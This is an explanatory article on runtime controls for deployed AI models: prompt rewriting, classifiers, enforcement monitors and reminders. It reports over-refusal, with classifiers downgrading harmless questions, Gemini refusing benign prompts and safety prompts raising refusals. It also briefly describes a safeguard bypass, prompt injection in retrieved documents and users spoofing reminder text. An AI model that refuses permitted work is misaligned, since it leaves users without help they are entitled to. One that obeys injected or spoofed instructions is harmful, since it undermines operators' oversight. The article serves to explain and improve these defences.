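# Runtime intervention in AI model outputs: prompt rewriting, enforcement during generation, routing and control loops

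## How a deployed language model turns a request into an answer

Runtime intervention means changing what a deployed AI model receives, computes or returns while it answers a request, without retraining it. Developers use it because retraining is slow, while the risks around the model and the rules that apply to it keep changing.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of general-purpose AI, the first stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers can correct one behaviour of a finished model without repeating that stage. They can adjust the model in the next stage, post-training, which uses less computing power but takes a good deal of human labour. Developers usually alternate between adjusting and testing until they are satisfied with the results. They can also add a line to the instructions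 that accompany every request, and this change can take effect the same afternoon.

In June 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took the quicker route of changing a model's instructions after tests of the model behind Claude Fable 5 found some worse responses than before in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report released with the model, reports that updated instructions on the company's own site, claude.ai, largely dealt with the problem, and that a correction in training would have to wait for future releases. Because the updated instructions apply on claude.ai, a business that reaches the same model another way does not get them automatically.

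A few weeks later, Anthropic made a different kind of repair after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company trained a new classifier in about two weeks. A classifier here is a smaller AI system that scores text for a category such as dangerous cybersecurity work. Anthropic reports that the new one blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic describes no change to the model itself.

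Bai, Liu and colleagues surveyed such techniques in *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (May 2026). They listed problems that developers cannot anticipate when they first train a model: new safety policies, legal requirements that differ between jurisdictions, contaminated source documents, and users who write prompts designed to defeat the safeguards. They do not think runtime control can replace a sound model, and fixed detectors remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt to them.

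### The model and the deployed system

A language model is a very large collection of numbers called weights, each of which sets the strength of one connection in a network of simple processing units. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed and are the same for every user. The deployed system is the model together with everything around it that shapes an answer, including hidden instructions, classifiers, filters and tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing.

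People use the two words interchangeably, usually without harm, but the difference mattered on June 9, 2026, when Anthropic released two products with the same weights. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners with the safeguards lifted in some areas. Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, with classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor's model. Requests that trigger a classifier go to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes the same arrangement.

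The June model's score on hacking tests depends on which configuration is tested. On tests of skills such as writing exploits, Mythos 5, which is the weights with little around them, scores far ahead of Opus 4.8. Fable 5, the configuration the public can use, scores about the same as Opus 4.8, because its classifiers detect the subject and Opus 4.8 supplies the answers. Anthropic chooses between the two configurations test by test and notes which one it used, and a score is hard to interpret without that note.

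Pruning (deleting weights) and unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a trained model) are closer to retraining than to runtime intervention, because pruning changes the model before any request arrives and unlearning usually does too. Bai and colleagues nevertheless include both among their methods of runtime control.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a travel company runs an assistant on another firm's model, and a customer types, "What is the capital of Germany, and will it rain there tomorrow?"

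The customer's sentence is a small part of the text that software assembles for the model. This text usually begins with the system prompt, which the customer does not normally see. The system prompt contains instructions from the developer or the travel company, such as "be polite", "recommend our hotels" and "do not give medical advice", along with facts such as today's date. The software may then search the company's travel guides and paste in a few passages, known as retrieved documents. It adds descriptions of available tools, such as a weather service, then any earlier conversation and the customer's question. The full text after every addition and rewrite is called the effective prompt.

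An intervention at this stage can add an instruction, leave out a document or reword the question. A classifier can also check the request before the model processes it.

The model computes with numbers, so a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks) and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. In an example from *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* (Raschka, 2026), "The capital of Germany is" becomes 785, 6722, 315, 9856, 374. If the assistant's answer so far is these five tokens, the model must now supply the sixth.

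The model turns each token number into a long list of values and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current models, every layer mixes in information from other positions in the text, so the values at "is" depend on "capital" and "Germany". These intermediate values are called activations. They depend on the text, unlike the weights, which are the same for every request. Some patterns in the activations correspond to recognisable features of the text, and software can intervene by adding to these patterns or limiting them while the computation runs.

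That requires access to the model's internals. The travel company rents the model over the internet, so it can change the prompt and inspect the text the model returns, but it ordinarily cannot access the activations.

After the last layer the model produces one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of token i, its probability is

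p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T, the temperature, is a setting that the operator chooses. Take an invented vocabulary of three tokens: "Berlin" with a logit of 6, "Bonn" with 3 and "a" with 2. At T = 1 the probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. At T = 2 they flatten to 73.6%, 16.4% and 10.0%.

The system then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. In the toy example at T = 1, about one answer in twenty-one is Bonn. The same request can get different answers from the same system, so a single transcript is weak evidence of what the system usually does.

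Software can change the logits before the softmax step. Setting the logit of "Berlin" to minus infinity reduces its probability to zero and raises the probabilities of the other two tokens to 73% for "Bonn" and 27% for "a". This guarantees that "Berlin" will not appear, but the answer is now wrong, because the remaining scores determine which token replaces it.

An intervention can also act on the draw of each word. In August 2026 Anthropic announced a watermark for future Claude models, a statistical pattern in the choice of words. According to The Free Press Journal, a secret key guides the choice when several wordings are equally natural. Anthropic says in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) that readers will not be able to tell marked text from unmarked text. According to the company's explanation, quoted by Android Authority, someone with the key can estimate how likely it is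 that Claude wrote part of a passage, though short samples give poor results.

After the system draws "Berlin", it appends the token to the sequence, and the model computes scores for the next token. The loop continues until the model produces a marker that ends the answer. Reasoning models run the same loop for longer, generating intermediate steps before the answer.

The weights contain no forecast for tomorrow, so the second half of the question needs a tool. The model generates a short request in an agreed format, naming the weather service, the city and the date. The surrounding software, often called scaffolding, recognises the format and queries the service itself rather than the model doing so. It adds the result to the context, and the model resumes generating. An AI agent is a model that runs in such a loop, with tools such as a web browser or a computer interface and a goal that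 may take many steps. At each tool call, the software can refuse the call, ask a person to approve it, or edit the result. Timing matters more with tools than with text, because the software can withhold text after the model has written it but cannot recall an email that the agent has already sent.

After the model finishes generating text, a last check may pass it, cut it, replace it or have the model try again. The delivered output is what the customer receives, and it may differ from the raw output, which is what the model would have returned without the intervention.

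The table follows the pipeline that Bai and colleagues draw, with a column for visibility added.

| Stage | What can be changed | Who can see the change |
|---|---|---|
| Assembling the prompt | Hidden instructions, retrieved documents, the wording of the question | Whoever runs the assembly software; the user only if shown the effective prompt |
| Checking the request | Whether the request proceeds, stops or goes to another model | The operator; the user if the system announces it |
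| Computing activations | The strength of internal patterns | Whoever runs the model; the text carries no label |
| Scoring and sampling tokens | Which tokens are possible, and how the draw works | Whoever runs the model; for a watermark, also anyone with the key |
| Checking the answer | Whether the text passes, or is cut, replaced or regenerated | The operator, who can hold both versions; the user notices a refusal more easily than a rewrite |
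| Calling tools | Whether a call runs, with what details, and what result returns | The operator; the tool's owner sees only the calls that arrive; the user if the interface shows them |

Much of the third column depends on what the operator decides. When a Fable 5 classifier stops a request, Anthropic's apps tell the user which model answered instead, and its developer API returns a reason for the refusal. Companies are not technically required to disclose this. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic at first planned to make unannounced changes to prompts and activations for one narrow class of requests, but dropped the plan within 48 hours.

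### Classifiers, thresholds and false positives

Several of these stages rely on a classifier, which takes in a request, a partial answer or a set of activations and returns a score, such as a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the text resembles dangerous biology. If the score reaches a threshold set by the operator, it raises a flag. The flag itself does not change the answer, but a separate part of the system may act on it. That action counts as enforcement if it serves to make a stated rule hold for the delivered answer.

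A flag on a harmful request is a true positive, and a flag on a harmless one is a false positive. A harmful request that gets through is a false negative, or a miss. Lowering the classifier's threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse, so reducing both kinds of error requires a better classifier.

Anthropic sets its cybersecurity classifiers to flag even requests that are probably benign, so only requests that look clearly safe get through. It calls this a "safety margin", and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The margin also helps against people who try to trick the classifier, because a small success may only unlock something within the margin that was unlikely to do harm anyway.

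Because harmful requests are rare, a classifier with low error rates can still flag far more harmless requests than harmful ones. If 100 out of a million requests are harmful, a classifier that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 95 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones. More than 99% of the flagged requests are harmless.

At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both true and false positives, so it does not show how many were mistakes. Some plainly look like mistakes. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that a writer for the newsletter Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" in launch week and was downgraded to the weaker model. By the time the article came out, the same question got a normal reply.

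Whether that was a false positive depends on what the classifier was meant to detect. It was wrong if the target was dangerous biology but right if the target was biology in general, and Anthropic had said at launch that it was sending most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8 for the time being. Anthropic has used the term both ways. In June it applied "false positives" to benign requests that it had knowingly chosen to block. In September it reported that Fable 5.1 produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but defined them as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". Under the September definition, blocking a harmless question that falls inside a deliberate safety margin is not an error, so a developer could lower its false positive count just by widening the list of things it means to block.

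## Measuring, flagging and enforcing

A measurement records or scores a system's behaviour without changing the answer being given, while an intervention can change what the user receives. A company can call both a log and a classifier that blocks answers "safeguards", but the log is a measurement and the classifier is an intervention. Flagging is one kind of measurement, and enforcing a stated rule is one kind of intervention.

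A component can intervene if giving it a different score could change what the user receives, with the request and random draws kept the same. This is true even if the component leaves a particular answer unchanged. If no score could change what the user receives, the component only measures.

An intervention counts as enforcement if its purpose is to make outputs follow a rule, so a filter that misses half its targets still enforces a rule, though badly. An adjustment that makes an assistant more cheerful is also an intervention, but it is enforcement only if someone has set a rule about cheerfulness.

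### Some hard cases

A log is a measurement whether nobody reads it or an engineer uses it a week later to retrain the model, because the original answer went out unchanged.

A warning beside an unchanged answer is harder to classify. Suppose the travel assistant answers a question about malaria tablets and the software displays "Ask a doctor" underneath. This is an intervention because it changes what the user receives, even though the model's words stay the same. It is also enforcement if the company's rule is that every medical answer must carry a warning, but not if the rule is "do not give medical advice", because the user still receives the advice. A warning that appears only on the operator's dashboard is a flag.

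In shadow mode, software runs an intervention and records what it would have done, but delivers the raw output. The code may be identical to a live filter's, but here it only measures, and developers can use the results to study the filter.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a checker that tests an assistant's answers against a company's policy and leaves customers to decide what to do with the result. According to AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*, the software translates each answer into logic before testing it. Suppose an employee with two years of full-time service asks about parental leave, and the assistant replies that she is eligible. The translation contains two premises (she works full-time and has 24 months of service) and one claim (she is eligible). The policy may prove the claim, contradict it or do neither.

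AWS states that the checks work "in detect mode only". They return findings, and the customer's application decides whether to serve the answer, rewrite it or do something else. The checks are therefore measurements, a finding that the answer contradicts the policy is a flag, and any enforcement is up to the application. AWS describes two ways of handling an answer that still fails after repeated rewriting. Its table of recommended actions has the application block the answer, while its diagram of the rewriting process has the application return the best version with a warning, so an answer that breaks the policy can still reach the user.

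### The allegation in Raine v. OpenAI

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in San Francisco over the suicide of their teenage son Adam. They allege in their *First Amended Complaint* that OpenAI's systems "tracked but never stopped" the pattern of his decline. According to the suit's figures, published by Tech Policy Press, the systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%.

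The parents also allege that OpenAI could have acted on the flags. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports their claim that the company could stop dangerous conversations and used the same technology to block requests for copyrighted material. The encyclopedia article *Raine v. OpenAI* reports a further claim that OpenAI launched GPT-4o, the model Adam used, after removing safety protocols that automatically ended conversations about suicide.

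If the allegations are true, OpenAI measured and flagged the conversation, but no enforcement step ended it. OpenAI may still have intervened in smaller ways. Fortune (2025) reports that the chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources, though often it did not. That was an intervention if software added the resources in response to a flag. The model may instead have produced them because of its training, independently of the flags.

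The measurements may have failed too. Courthouse News reports the parents' claim that an image Adam sent on the day he died scored 0% for self-harm risk. That image would not have triggered an automatic stop set to a high score, although earlier messages could have. Just over half of the 377 flagged messages scored 50% or less, so the outcome would also have depended on the threshold.

Fortune reported that, in a blog post on the day of the filing, OpenAI said GPT-5 had made significant progress in avoiding emotional reliance and reducing sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* lists safeguards the company said it already had, such as blocking self-harm instructions and directing users to helplines. OpenAI was also exploring one-click calls to emergency services or relatives.

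In late 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described families still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI liable. By April the state court had combined a related murder-suicide case with a dozen others, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

More suits followed in October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted eight by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs within one week. In a suit described in LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), the parents allege that OpenAI was technically able to flag dangerous conversations or restrict users but failed to intervene. Plaintiffs can thus argue that a company able to flag conversations should have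 done more.

### What a monitor can enforce

Computer security has a theory of enforcement that predates today's language models. Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that follow a program step by step and halt it if the next step would break a rule. Such a monitor has a record of the steps so far, but no information about later steps or what the program would have done in other circumstances.

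Schneider showed that these monitors can enforce only rules of a certain kind. The rule must judge each run of the program by itself, without comparing it with other runs. Write P(r) for "run r obeys the rule". Two further conditions must hold:

- If P(r) is false for a finite run r, it stays false however the run continues.
- If P(r) is false for any run r, it is already false after some finite number of steps.

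Rules that meet all these conditions are called safety properties, which means that any violation happens at a definite point and cannot be repaired afterwards. The term does not refer to harm as such.

Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to the second state, and from then on any attempt to send a message halts the program.

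"Every invoice must eventually be paid" is not a safety property, because an unpaid invoice could always be paid later. A 30-day deadline gives the violation a definite date, but halting the program on day 29 doesn't prevent it, because time keeps passing and the invoice stays unpaid. Schneider makes this point about time limits in general. Halting can enforce a limit counted in program steps, because it also stops the count.

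Rules about leaks fail for another reason. Whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different, and a single run cannot show that. A rule that an assistant must give men and women the same advice has the same problem, because one transcript does not show what the assistant would have told a user of the other sex.

Halting also makes it easy to enforce a rule uselessly. As Schneider notes, a monitor that enforces a stricter rule also enforces the original one, and the strictest rule forbids everything. Good enforcement must therefore meet two conditions. Enforcement is sound if the delivered run always obeys the rule, and transparent if a run that already obeyed the rule comes through unchanged. If E(r) is what the monitor delivers when the program attempts r, soundness means P(E(r)) is true for every r, and transparency means E(r)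 = r whenever P(r) is true.

Lujo Bauer, Jarred Ligatti and David Walker gave monitors more powers in *More Enforceable Security Policies*. Their edit automata can suppress an action without ending the program, and can insert actions of their own.

A travel agent program might have a rule that, once it has read a customer's file, it must write a log entry immediately before sending any email. It tries to read the file, search for hotels, email a hotel and answer the customer, in that order. The email breaks the rule because there is no log entry immediately before it. The table compares this run with one that obeys the rule because the program sends the email before reading the file.

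| Monitor | Read, search, email, answer becomes | Search, email, read, answer becomes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Read, search, email, answer (breaks the rule) | Unchanged |
| Halts at a violation | Read, search | Unchanged |
| Suppresses the violating step | Read, search, answer | Unchanged |
| Inserts what is missing | Read, search, log, email, answer | Unchanged |
| Suppresses every email | Read, search, answer | Search, read, answer (not transparent) |

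The three monitors in the middle rows are sound and transparent on these runs, but the customer would notice the difference between them. Halting leaves the customer without an answer, while suppression can leave the agent telling the customer it sent an email that never went out. Transparency applies only to runs that already obeyed the rule, so it does not help to choose between repairs.

Edit automata can also enforce some rules that are not safety properties. Suppose a booking is acceptable only if a payment follows. A run that contains only the booking breaks the rule, but adding the payment would fix it. A monitor that can only halt the run must either forbid the booking or risk an unpaid one. An edit automaton can hold the booking until the payment is made, then release both.

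These results assume that nothing bypasses the monitor. The slide deck *Science of Security Historical Perspective* lists the conditions for a reference monitor, a concept from Anderson's 1972 work. The monitor must get control at every event relevant to the rule, block any event that would break the rule, and be protected from tampering.

AWS's checker shows how easily the first condition can fail. On two of its interfaces, if a developer forgets to tag the text for checking, the request succeeds without a check or an error message. The only sign is that a counter in the response reads zero. According to Schneider, agents' actions pose a related problem because a rule about sending messages works only if the monitor recognises every way of sending one, including obscure ones.

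A rule in the system prompt is hard to protect from tampering, because the model that is supposed to follow the rule also processes the user's attempts to override it. A separate program that checks tool calls does not have to take instructions from the user.

Supervisory control theory, a branch of engineering, separates controllable events, which a supervisor can prevent, from uncontrollable ones. A rule is enforceable only if no uncontrollable event can turn an allowed history into a forbidden one. If such an event is possible, the supervisor must act earlier. Basin et al. (2012) added a similar distinction to Schneider's theory, between actions a monitor can prevent and those it can only observe.

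For a chatbot, the user's next message and the passage of time are uncontrollable. An operator cannot guarantee that customers will never type a card number into the chat, but it can remove the number before the text reaches the model.

### Where language models strain the theory

Schneider's monitors rely on exact tests, such as whether a program has read a file. No program can test exactly whether a paragraph is harmful, so developers use a classifier's score instead. They can then guarantee at most that no text scoring above the threshold reaches the user. The enforcement is unsound with respect to the rule people care about when the classifier misses harmful text, and less than transparent when it flags harmless text.

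Streaming adds a timing problem. Many chatbots display text while the model is still generating it, and the operator cannot retract a sentence once a user has read it. Suppose a travel assistant writes "You do not need a visa if you hold an EU passport." The first six words are wrong for many travellers, but the complete sentence may be right. A monitor that checks each word as it appears must either let those six words through or stop a possibly correct answer.

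The software can avoid this by holding back each sentence until it is complete, as an edit automaton would. The user waits slightly longer, but the check can consider the whole sentence. If a problem becomes visible only in the fifth paragraph, the user has already received the first four, unless the operator holds back the entire answer.

### Checking agents against rules about order and timing

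*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) describes a method called TRAC. A language model labels whether an event, such as greeting a customer, has happened. A logic program then checks whether the events occurred in the required order.

The rules are in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "next" to ordinary logic. After each step, the program rewrites the rule as whatever remains to be done. If an agent must pick something up and later put it down, the remaining rule after the pickup is "eventually put it down". A rule that reduces to "false" is violated, and one that reduces to "true" is satisfied. Until then, the verdict is undecided.

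One of the researchers' examples is the rule that a valid invoice must eventually be paid. Schneider's argument implies that no finite log can violate this rule, because payment might still come. TRAC could show that a payment is outstanding, but it could not report a violation unless the company set a deadline. The researchers prove that TRAC's verdicts of "violated" and "satisfied" are always correct if the labeller makes no mistakes.

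In practice, labellers make mistakes. The researchers tested six language models in three simulated settings. In a science laboratory, the models labelled 98–99% of events correctly. In a cooking game, five of them reached 98–99% and the smallest reached 87%. In a truck delivery problem, all six labelled only 77–79% correctly, so the proof's condition did not hold.

The researchers then compared TRAC with language models that judged the logs directly. The logs came from other models attempting tasks under rules such as "examine an item immediately after taking it". Over 40 runs, the researchers scored each method by F1, which combines the share of reported findings that are correct with the share of real ones that are reported. TRAC scored highest in all three settings, and with a small labeller it beat the largest judge models.

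Giving the judges the correct labels did not reliably improve their scores, which suggests that they struggled with order and timing rather than with recognising events. However, the comparison favours TRAC in one respect, because TRAC itself produced the answer key from exact labels, and a judge lost marks if it read an ambiguous English rule differently.

A separate test used artificial logs in which two relevant events were between 1 and 1,000 steps apart. With a simple rule, smaller models began to fail at a gap of about 10 steps and their accuracy fell almost to chance, while the strongest models remained accurate. With a more complicated rule, the strongest models also became less accurate. Newer models have since replaced those named in the study, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and may do better.

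The last experiment added interventions. Before an agent acted, the software sampled possible continuations to estimate the risk of a violation within the next three steps. If the risk was too high, it used one of these methods:

- generate five possible actions and choose the one with the fewest predicted violations
- add the endangered rule to the prompt, with an instruction to double-check
- take the action from a second copy of the model, prompted only to follow the rules and not to complete the task

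The researchers ran each method 40 times in each setting. For every combination of model and setting, at least one method reduced violations, though a given method could still fail in a given setting. They found no significant loss in task performance. They chose models that were capable but not so capable that violations were rare, which left more room for improvement than the strongest models would.

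The result is weaker than soundness. Alamdari and colleagues define an intervening monitor as one whose changes do not reduce the predicted chance of a good outcome. Taken literally, this definition includes a program that changes nothing, so the reductions they measured are better evidence for the method than the definition is.

### Whether the body that measures should also intervene

A 2026 article from ISACA, a professional association for IT audit and security, argues that records alone come too late. In its example, an employee asks an internal assistant to summarise a transaction, and the assistant retrieves documents the employee is not cleared to read. A good log would help the later investigation, but the employee would already have the summary. The author wants systems to be able to allow an action, restrict it, or stop it and call in a person before the damage is done.

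The article distinguishes the point where a system decides whether an action may proceed from the point where it applies that decision. The author says many companies can score risks but have nothing in the live system that could stop an action. The Raines allege something similar about OpenAI. The author also concedes that intervening too aggressively makes a system less useful, and that the control layer can become a new point of failure if nobody has decided what happens when it breaks down.

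The argument against combining the roles is that it weakens the auditor's independence. An auditor that designs a filter and later reports on the filtered system is partly assessing its own work, so it has a reason to overlook the filter's mistakes. The operator can also blame the auditor when something goes wrong. Financial auditors stay out of their clients' bookkeeping for much the same reason. The auditor's scores may also stop describing the operator's own system, since they reflect the auditor's changes as well.

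This is a good reason to separate the organisations, but a weak reason to leave measurements unconnected to any control. Enforcement that responds to violations has to detect them first, and the operator can do both, while an outside auditor only measures. Alamdari and colleagues point out that any monitor can also audit a stored log by checking it one step at a time. An operator could therefore enforce a rule live while an auditor applied the same rule to the log. But the auditor would need its own labeller, because a shared one would repeat the operator's mistakes.

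## Rewriting the prompt before the model reads it

Changing the prompt is often the easiest way to intervene, because it needs no access to the model's internals. The travel company from the earlier example could do it with a few lines of code. Developers use "prompt rewriting" to describe several operations, in which software adds to the user's words, removes some of them, rephrases the request, or replaces it with a different one.

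### Four operations

Operators usually write additional instructions in advance, and software inserts them into every request or only when a classifier flags one. Google Cloud's *System instructions for safety* offers developers ready-made lines to paste in, such as a ban on profanity and a set reply for prohibited topics. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes the conditional version, in which software can add instructions to the system prompt if a classifier detects a possible attempt to produce spam or malware. For example, a request to "write 300 different emails telling people they have won a prize" would reach the model unchanged, but with a line such as "the user may be preparing spam, so do not write bulk messages" before it.

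Removing text from a prompt requires a way to detect it and a choice of what to put in its place. To protect personal data, software can look for patterns such as card numbers and replace each with a placeholder that a programmer has chosen. "My card 4929 1234 5678 9012 was charged twice" becomes "My card (number removed) was charged twice". Bai and colleagues describe the aim as masking the sensitive part while keeping the information needed for the task.

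Removal also helps against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the model in a web page or document. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* advises developers to run the tool, send its raw output to a small model (Claude Haiku 5.5) and ask it whether the text contains instructions that try to redirect the assistant. The main model gets the text only if the small one finds none. A false positive therefore withholds the whole document. If a city guide tells walkers to "ignore the earlier directions and take the tram", the screen might withhold the guide from a travel assistant, which then couldn't use it to recommend the tram.

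Another language model usually writes the paraphrase. The software sends that model the request with instructions to keep the meaning, then passes only the result to the main model. For example, "berlin rain tmrw?? need coat" might become "Will it rain in Berlin tomorrow, and do I need a coat?" The tidier version may get a better answer. Rewording can also disrupt attacks that depend on exact wording, and Bai and colleagues list paraphrasing among the baseline defences.

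Substitution changes the request itself, sometimes by a single word. *First Token Matters* (2026) gives instructions for turning a harmful prompt into a safe one with as few changes as possible. In one example, "Teach children how to access and use firearms" becomes "Teach children how to access and use tools". The paper uses such pairs to study how models come to refuse or comply, not as a defence for a live product.

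The firearms example keeps nearly all the original wording and the Berlin example keeps very little, so similar wording is a poor sign of similar meaning. A better test is whether a good answer to the rewritten prompt would also be a good answer to the original, which a lesson on hammers would not be.

### DALL-E 3

OpenAI built rewriting into DALL-E 3, the image generator it added to ChatGPT in autumn 2023. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the user talks to GPT-4, which writes the image model's prompt. GPT-4 adds details to vague requests to make the picture more compelling. It also applies OpenAI's rules by removing the names of public figures, describing branded objects generically and giving attributes such as ethnicity to people the user left unspecified. For example, "Lebron James as a jockey" becomes "A professional basketball player as a jockey". Willison (2023),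 in *Now add a walrus*, wrote within weeks of the launch that users could not prompt DALL-E 3 directly.

The rule about attributes followed an early trial in which the people in the pictures were mostly white, young and female. OpenAI tuned GPT-4's instructions so the model would describe a wider range of people when the user had not said whom to show.

OpenAI concedes that automatic rewriting may change what a prompt means. In one example, it added a middle-aged Filipino man with curly hair and a young white woman with freckles to a scene of tiny potato kings. In another, adding "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man reading in a park changed both the man and the park behind him.

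OpenAI chose between versions by scoring how well each one matched the company's idea of good behaviour. The original instructions scored 60.8 and the tuned ones 64.0. A second round of rewriting by a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 raised the score to 77.1, but OpenAI launched with the version that scored 64.0 after weighing speed, performance and user experience. The scores did not directly measure whether users got the picture they wanted.

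OpenAI also tried 500 prompts from the trial that were likely to produce public figures. About 0.7% still produced one, GPT-4 refused 33.8%, the image component blocked 29.0%, and the rest produced images without a public figure. OpenAI tested refusals, blocklists, rewriting and image filters together, so the results do not show how much the rewriting contributed.

Developers who use DALL-E 3 through OpenAI's API receive the revised prompt with the image and can compare it with what the user typed. The user sees the revised prompt only if the developer displays it.

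Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured how the rewriting affected users who did not know that software might alter their prompts. In December 2023 they asked people to reproduce a target picture as closely as possible in at least ten attempts, and analysed the results of 1,893 participants. They randomly assigned each person to the older DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 with its normal rewriting, or DALL-E 3 with a hidden instruction to leave prompts alone. They scored the pictures with CLIP, a network that turns images into lists of numbers so that similar images get similar lists.

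DALL-E 3 raised average similarity to the target by 0.0164 over DALL-E 2 without the normal rewriting, but by only 0.0069 with it. Rewriting therefore removed 58% of the better model's benefit (95% confidence interval: 40% to 76%). That benefit was modest even without rewriting, at about 0.19 standard deviations. The true loss may be larger, because the hidden instruction did not prevent all rewriting in the comparison group. The researchers looked through the revised prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or subtly changed the meaning.

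The task put the rewriter at a disadvantage because it rewarded exact copying, while OpenAI had designed the rewriting to make vague requests more interesting. Someone who types "a nice card for my aunt" may welcome that help. Later, in March 2025, OpenAI made GPT-4o's own image generation the default in ChatGPT in place of DALL-E 3.

### Gemini's pictures of people

Google added a feature for generating pictures of people to its Gemini app at the start of February 2024 and withdrew it three weeks later. Users had received images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, according to Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024), and Gemini had apparently refused to draw white people. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reports that Google paused the feature on a Thursday and published its explanation the next day.

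In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) described two faults. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world, but had not accounted for requests where a range would clearly be wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

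Raghavan mentions "tuning" but not prompt rewriting. "Tuning" could mean further training or a change to hidden instructions. In the DALL-E 3 system card, OpenAI used the word for hidden instructions, while Michigan Public (2024) took Google to mean fine-tuning, a form of training. It is therefore unclear from Google's account whether software rewrote the prompts.

A rewriting rule could easily produce the same failure. If software adds variety whenever the user has not specified an ethnicity, it needs some way to recognise what the context already implies. "German soldiers in 1943" largely implies an ethnicity without mentioning it, whereas "football players" does not.

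Michigan Public reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised structural changes, updated product guidelines, better launch processes and more adversarial testing in a note to staff. Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature came back. Google began restoring it in August 2024, first for paying users, replacing Imagen 2 with a newer image model, Imagen 3.

### Reminders in long conversations

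Models can become less reliable at following their instructions as a conversation grows. Pydantic, which makes tools for software developers, calls this "instruction fade" and documents a tool that repeats the instructions during the conversation, either at fixed intervals or when the software detects some condition.

Anthropic does this in its own apps. In autumn 2025, *System Prompts*, its page of standing instructions for those apps, included a warning to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 that they might forget their instructions in long conversations, and that Anthropic might add reminders to the end of the person's message. The page's April 2026 entry for Claude Opus 4.7 lists six kinds of reminder, including "cyber_warning", "ethics_reminder" and "long_conversation_reminder", but not their wording. A classifier flag or some other condition triggers them.

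The reminder arrives inside the user's message, so a user can copy its format and claim that Anthropic sent the text. Anthropic tells the model to treat such text with caution if it encourages behaviour that conflicts with the model's values, and adds that real reminders never loosen the model's restrictions.

The placement may also confuse the conversation. UX Magazine's *The Long Conversation Problem* relays users' complaints that extended chats with Claude turn into discussions of the reminders. These complaints show that the problem occurs but don't measure how often.

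Pydantic's tool adds its reminder after saving the conversation history, so the model receives the reminder but the saved history doesn't include it. This stops reminders from piling up over a long session. But a developer who later reads the saved conversation will see the answer without the instruction that shaped it, unless a separate log records the prompt the model received.

### Safety, refusals and quality

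Researchers were adding safety reminders to prompts by 2023. One early defence, the self-reminder, wrapped each user message in a line or two of instructions to answer responsibly. It is now outdated because newer models have replaced the ones it protected, but researchers still test versions of the idea.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports one such test, on requests whose harmful meaning becomes clear only when a model combines information from a long text. The researchers added a system prompt in which they asked the model to consider the potential harm of the combined information before responding. All three models they tested became safer on average.

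The added prompt also led to more refusals of harmless requests. The researchers asked 100 benign but sensitive questions at three context lengths. GPT-5.2 refused 2.3% of them without the added prompt and 13.3% with it. For GPT-oss-20b, a smaller model from OpenAI, refusals rose from 4.7% to 11.7%. The researchers counted only complete refusals, so these figures exclude any answers that became vague or partial.

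Added instructions can make ordinary work worse too. In April 2026 Anthropic reversed a prompt change after finding that, in combination with others, it had hurt the coding quality of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Several changes had reached different users at different times, and together they looked like a broad decline. Anthropic's tests did not at first reproduce the problems users reported.

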